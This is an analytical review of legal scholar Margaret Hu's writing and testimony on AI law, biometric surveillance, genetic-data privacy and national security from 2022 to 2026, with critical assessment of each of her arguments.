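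The top entry on the lab's news list, still there in November 2026, may describe another role. It says Hu will play "a leading role" in bringing scholars together and educating policymakers, lawyers, journalists and the public on national security, including the law on AI, but doesn't name the post or the organisation. The law school probably posted the entry in the last days of July 2026. It was online by 1 August and appears above one about her Illinois testimony on 21 July, in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest.

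The description would suit a position with the ABA's Standing Committee. It doesn't fit the advisory seat well, because Hu already held that seat the previous November and advisers aren't normally said to lead. A new ABA appointment is possible, since the association's presidents take office in August, but a research centre or another legal organisation could have offered her a similar role. The post can't count as a confirmed part of her career until someone names it.

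## Work on AI law since 2022: articles, casebook and testimony

Since 2022 Hu has mostly written about what happens to constitutional rights when governments and companies use AI to identify and judge people. She tends to be more precise about the gaps in existing law than about how to fill them.

### Facial recognition as a witness

Hu (2022), in *Biometrics and an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that any discussion of an AI bill of rights has to address biometric data. Police forces, border agencies and the military use AI systems that identify people by their physical traits. She thought anyone who overlooked these systems in that discussion would underestimate the threat to constitutional rights. The article came out a few months before the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

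Part of her argument concerns criminal trials, where the Sixth Amendment entitles defendants to know the accusation and to confront the witnesses against them. Suppose software compares a blurry shop video with a million photographs and ranks one man first. His lawyer can cross-examine the detective who ran the search, but the detective may not know why the software picked the defendant. Hu wants defendants to be able to find out where the data came from, how the algorithm works and who interpreted the result.

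She draws on the legal scholar Andrea Roth, who suggests that such software might count as a "witness". Federal appeals courts have generally taken the opposite view of data that a machine produces by itself. A right to confront the software would also be limited in practice, because police often treat a match as a lead and then look for other evidence, so the software may never come up at trial. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose every face search would probably help more defendants.

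### AI as a rival to constitutional law

On 8 November 2023 Hu told the Senate's homeland security committee that "either the Law governs AI, or AI governs the Law". Her written testimony is much more abstract than her articles. She calls AI "more of a philosophy than a technology", because people build assumptions into it about what counts as knowledge and how to classify the world. Governments and companies already use it to make decisions about people, so she thinks it could come to compete with the Constitution as a way of governing. The Constitution divides power and lets people challenge its use, while AI can concentrate power in private hands and make decisions that may be almost impossible to challenge.

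She compares the two through three "opaque boxes", meaning stages at which outsiders struggle to see what is going on:

| Opaque box | In AI | In constitutional law |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Data and algorithms that outsiders can't inspect or understand | A text that leaves most of its philosophy unstated |
| Translation | Beliefs that builders, sellers and users bring to a system, often without noticing | Judges' competing methods of interpretation |
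| Application | Effects on society that people may not be aware of | The way the whole system distributes power and rights |

When an agency uses software to look for fraud in benefit claims, the design problem is that nobody may be able to explain why it flagged a particular claimant. The agency's choice to look for overpayments and not for people who received too little is a matter of translation. If caseworkers then stop reading the flagged files themselves, the software has changed how the agency governs, which Hu would call application.

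The comparison works best for translation, since engineers and judges both make contestable choices that can look merely technical. It works badly for accountability, because anyone can read the Constitution, judges usually publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal, while a company can change its model overnight without telling anyone. Hu's warning depends on this difference, but calling both systems opaque obscures it. "AI" also covers too many kinds of systems, from spam filters to fraud detectors, to represent a single philosophy of government, even if some of them share mathematics.

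Hu also adapts the work of Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, who describes free speech as a triangle of governments, technology companies and speakers. She adds AI systems as a fourth corner and applies this model to constitutional rights in general. The claimant in the fraud example would have to deal with an agency, a software company and a system that neither can fully explain.

The fourth corner usefully draws attention to that last difficulty. But an AI system can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, and treating it as a separate party might help the company blame its product. Hu seems aware of the danger. In her 2026 interview with Hester, she said that theories of legal personhood for robots and chatbots could open "a real Pandora's box".

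In her testimony, Hu lists many risks, from predictive policing to lost jobs, and concludes that law must govern AI, but she names no bill and doesn't propose an agency or a specific rule. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who testified at the same hearing, wanted to steer AI towards tools that help workers and citizens and away from automation and surveillance. Hu's position was closer to that of Shannon Vallor, a University of Edinburgh philosopher known for comparing AI to a mirror that reflects the human past back at its users.

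Acemoglu's aim was the easiest of the three to turn into policy, because Congress can use taxes and research funding to favour one kind of technology. Hu's testimony was more useful for judging other people's bills, for example by whether someone could still discover and contest an automated decision.

### Data vaults and national security

Hu was more concrete in an essay for a Fordham symposium held five days before the Senate hearing. In *National Security and Federalizing Data Privacy Infrastructure for AI Governance*, Hu, Behar and Ottenheimer (2024) proposed thinking of the systems that protect personal data as critical infrastructure, like dams or the power supply. They see weak privacy as a security problem because hostile governments can buy, steal or scrape Americans' data and use it for espionage or propaganda. The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and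 it added election systems to one of them in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election.

Their case study is Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. A December 2022 decree set up a public company to support personal "data vaults" for the region's 6.5 million people. Normally every shop, bank and app keeps its own copy of a customer's details. With a vault, people keep the details in one place and decide who can see them. A woman renting a flat could let the landlord see proof of her salary, then check later what he had opened and when. If she withdrew her consent, the system would notify him.

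The notice wouldn't erase any copy he had already made, so she would still depend on privacy law and his willingness to obey it. A vault also wouldn't remove the data that brokers already hold, which is probably what a foreign government would buy. The essay gives no results from Flanders. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Flanders wasn't necessarily acting for national security reasons. They say other countries should look further into vaults once someone can assess how well they work.

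Two of the three authors also had ties to Inrupt, which supplies technology to Flanders and was founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. Davi Ottenheimer was an Inrupt vice president, as the essay discloses, and Eliott Behar, a privacy lawyer, had written for the company's blog. These ties are a reason for caution about the product, the only one the authors examine in detail, but they don't refute the argument.

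The national security argument clearly supports only part of the protection Hu wants. In *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology*, Swire and Sacks (2026) critically assess recent US measures that restrict sending personal data to "countries of concern", especially China. They describe these as the first US laws to treat personal data as a technology with both military and civilian uses. Such laws may keep the renter's salary records from the Chinese government while allowing an American data broker to sell them to an American insurer, which Hu also wants to protect against.

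### The 23andMe bankruptcy

Hu made the security argument before the House Oversight Committee on 10 June 2025, as the Democratic minority's witness. The hearing was about 23andMe, a company that sells home DNA tests and had filed for bankruptcy that March. Hu said that the company held data on more than 15 million people and that a breach in 2023 had exposed almost 7 million. The company had agreed to a $30 million settlement over the breach.

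23andMe's most valuable asset was its genetic database. The drug company Regeneron had bid $256 million, and the TTAM Research Institute, 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki's nonprofit, had countered with $305 million. The bankruptcy judge had appointed as ombudsman a privacy scholar, Neil Richards, who could only give advice. 23andMe had also cut more than 40% of its staff, and Hu asked who was left to protect the data.

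Her national security argument starts from the permanence of DNA and how much of it relatives share. A soldier who has never taken a test may be identifiable through a cousin who has. The Pentagon warned service members about home DNA kits in 2019. After the 2023 breach, a lawsuit alleged that lists of customers with particular ethnic backgrounds had appeared on the dark web. These examples make surveillance and blackmail plausible. Hu also mentions biological warfare but doesn't explain how an enemy would use ancestry data to make a weapon.

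The law already dealt with part of the foreign threat. Hu pointed out that nothing barred foreign investment in DNA-testing companies, and she mentioned the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. She didn't mention the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which had begun two months earlier to restrict bulk transfers of genetic data to China and several other countries. The program grew out of a 2024 executive order that her Fordham essay had welcomed. The Atlantic Council's *The US AI Health Data Collision* (2026) calls both measures notable for governing data flows across borders. Neither would have stopped an American buyer from finding new uses for the data.

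Hu wanted Congress to create oversight for sensitive genetic data modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages air traffic, sets safety standards and works closely with the military. The comparison is useful because the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft before it crashes, whereas 23andMe's customers received their settlement after the breach. But Hu didn't say whether DNA companies would need a licence or which agency would inspect them.

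Hu asked Congress to pass federal privacy and cybersecurity laws first, then a federal AI law. Those would help with much more than bankruptcies, but would take much longer to pass than a narrow change to the Bankruptcy Code requiring companies to get customers' consent before selling their genetic data. Several senators proposed a bill along those lines in 2025, the Don't Sell My DNA Act.

The judge approved the sale to Wojcicki's nonprofit on 27 June 2025, and the parties completed it in July. The buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. That avoided the outcome Hu feared most, though customers now depend heavily on the new owner keeping its promises. Congress had still not passed the general laws she wanted when she told Hester in her 2026 interview that the country had no comprehensive federal framework for AI, cybersecurity or data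 privacy.

### A manhunt in New York

Hu wrote about policing again in an article on the search for the gunman who killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. *Facial Recognition AI* (Hu, 2025) describes how New York's police had access to more than 18,000 linked cameras and to facial recognition software. They found their suspect, Luigi Mangione, five days later because a customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognized him and told an employee, who called the police.

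The man in the footage usually wore a hood and a mask. The best picture, from a hostel, showed his face at an angle. The police database mainly covered people with an arrest record, and state law kept the police from searching driver's licence photographs. Clearview AI, a company that has copied billions of photographs from the web, might have had pictures the police lacked, but it isn't known whether investigators used it.

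Hu concludes that giving up privacy doesn't necessarily help the police catch suspects, and that the benefits of the technology are largely unproven. One failed search is weak evidence for these conclusions. The cameras produced the picture that the customer recognized, so the surveillance worked even though the face matching didn't. Hu herself notes that federal officials used facial recognition to identify participants in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021.

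Her constitutional argument applies even when the technology works. A man who covers his face may evade it, but thousands of people walk past the same cameras with their faces uncovered, some on the way to a protest or a clinic. Current Fourth Amendment law gives people little claim to privacy in what they show in public or hand over to a company.

Hu's best precedent is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location records, partly because such records could give a "comprehensive chronicle" of someone's life. A month of face matches across a city could give one too. A single search for one murder suspect reveals far less, so a court could accept her argument and still allow what the New York police did.

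For now, most challenges to facial recognition rely on consumer and privacy law. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses. In 2025 a judge approved a separate class settlement that promised people in the database a payout from a 23% stake in the company. The court valued the stake at about $51.75 million, but class members will be paid only after an event such as a sale or stock market listing.

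Hu's strongest example for a broader law is the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the commission, between 2012 and 2020 the company's software alerted staff to shoppers it matched to suspected criminals. Employees followed some of these shoppers, searched them or called the police. The commission treated this as a consumer problem, although a false match could end in an arrest. Hu therefore wants one federal AI law that covers both civil and criminal harm.

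Hu recommends studying the European Union's AI Act, which bans some live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police. It classes other biometric identification as high-risk and requires testing and human oversight. The Act probably wouldn't have blocked the New York search, because it allows the police to check recorded images of a murder suspect if those conditions are met, but the testing could still matter a great deal. Hu cites a 2019 federal study that found false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though the gap varied widely between products.

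### A casebook that starts with rights

Aspen Publishing first approached Hu about a textbook around 2017–18. She told Hester that law schools were starting to offer seminars on AI and had no textbook for them. Her articles already covered cybersurveillance and algorithmic discrimination, the subject of *Algorithmic Jim Crow*. The casebook, *AI Law and Policy*, was published on 29 July 2025 and has 1,110 pages and 28 chapters in five parts.

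Students read about discrimination, transparency, privacy and personhood before they reach the main chapters on legislation. European law begins in chapter 9 and American federal and state law in chapter 11. Hu told Hester that she wants readers to judge each development by whether it fits the rule of law and the ideals of the country's founding and of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the Constitution first guaranteed equal protection.

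That approach gives students a standard that will outlast any particular statute. It probably helps more with government surveillance than with disputes over who pays when an AI product injures someone, which the book covers in chapter 19.

National security doesn't get its own chapter in the casebook until chapter 27. This is surprising because Hu had told Congress the month before that genetic data was at the centre of "a new battlefield". But teachers can take the chapters in any order, so the late position may be little indication of how important she thinks the subject is.

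The book consists mostly of original documents, including court complaints, proposed laws and congressional testimony. Such material goes out of date quickly in this field, but Aspen Publishing presents the book as a history of how people first tried to govern AI, so a superseded bill can still be worth reading.

The evidence about the book's success comes from Hu's employer. William & Mary Law School's *Margaret Hu Releases Leading Casebook on AI and Law* reports that it became Amazon's best-selling new release in "Internet and Computer Law" and that law school courses have adopted it. The Amazon ranking covers only new books in a narrow category, and the school doesn't give sales figures or name the courses. An independent review by someone who had taught from the book would better support calling it "leading".

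### Police AI and the innovation objection

On 21 July 2026 Hu testified to the Illinois civil rights advisory committee, which had been studying police use of AI since February. According to William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu Serves as Expert Witness on AI in Law Enforcement*, she described uses ranging from constant surveillance to writing police reports. She said AI could help prosecutors and public defenders with their caseloads, but warned that biased data, invented output or a misread result could lead to false arrests.

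She recommended that the committee look to constitutional rights, technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU, and Illinois's biometric privacy law. The Illinois law is an awkward model for policing because it requires private companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data but exempts state and local government agencies. Legislators would have to extend it to the police, and the consent requirement would be hard to apply to suspects.

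Another witness, Brandon Garrett of Duke, proposes a more specific remedy. He argues that governments should protect due process by using "glass box" AI, whose reasoning people can interpret (Duke Law, 2026). A city could require such systems in its software contracts. They would also address the problem Hu raised in 2022, because a defence lawyer could at least ask why the system chose the defendant.

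When Hester asked about the common objection that such rules slow innovation, Hu replied that "AI innovation demands strong legal regimes" and gave intellectual property as an example. Inventors take risks because patents and copyrights let them profit from the results, and those rights need courts to enforce them.

The example shows that innovation needs some law, which few critics would deny. But unlike a patent, which gives a company something to sell, a testing requirement takes time and money before the company can sell anything. A small firm might abandon a product because of such a requirement, and patents don't solve that problem. Hu's reply doesn't address the R Street Institute's position in *Leveraging AI and Emerging Technology to Enhance Data Privacy and Security*. The think tank supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, as she does, but wants the rules for AI itself to stay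 flexible so that they promote innovation.

Hu could have drawn a better defence from her own work. The Fordham essay cites research by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Katherine Strandburg, who argue that privacy regulation can support innovation by correcting failures in the market for information. It also quotes the Flemish leader Jan Jambon, who said that the free flow of data would boost the economy but "requires trust". If customers can't tell a careful DNA company from a careless one, the careful company gets little reward for spending more on security. A common standard could help it compete. Hu hasn't proposed a rule in enough detail to tell whether that gain would exceed the cost of compliance.

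Hu calls for omnibus laws but also supports more flexible approaches. In the same interview, she praised NIST's voluntary risk framework, outside audits and "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision. She expects AI law to develop by trial and error, as environmental law did. A statute that set out basic rights and left the technical standards to an agency would make that easier, because the agency could revise the standards without waiting for Congress.
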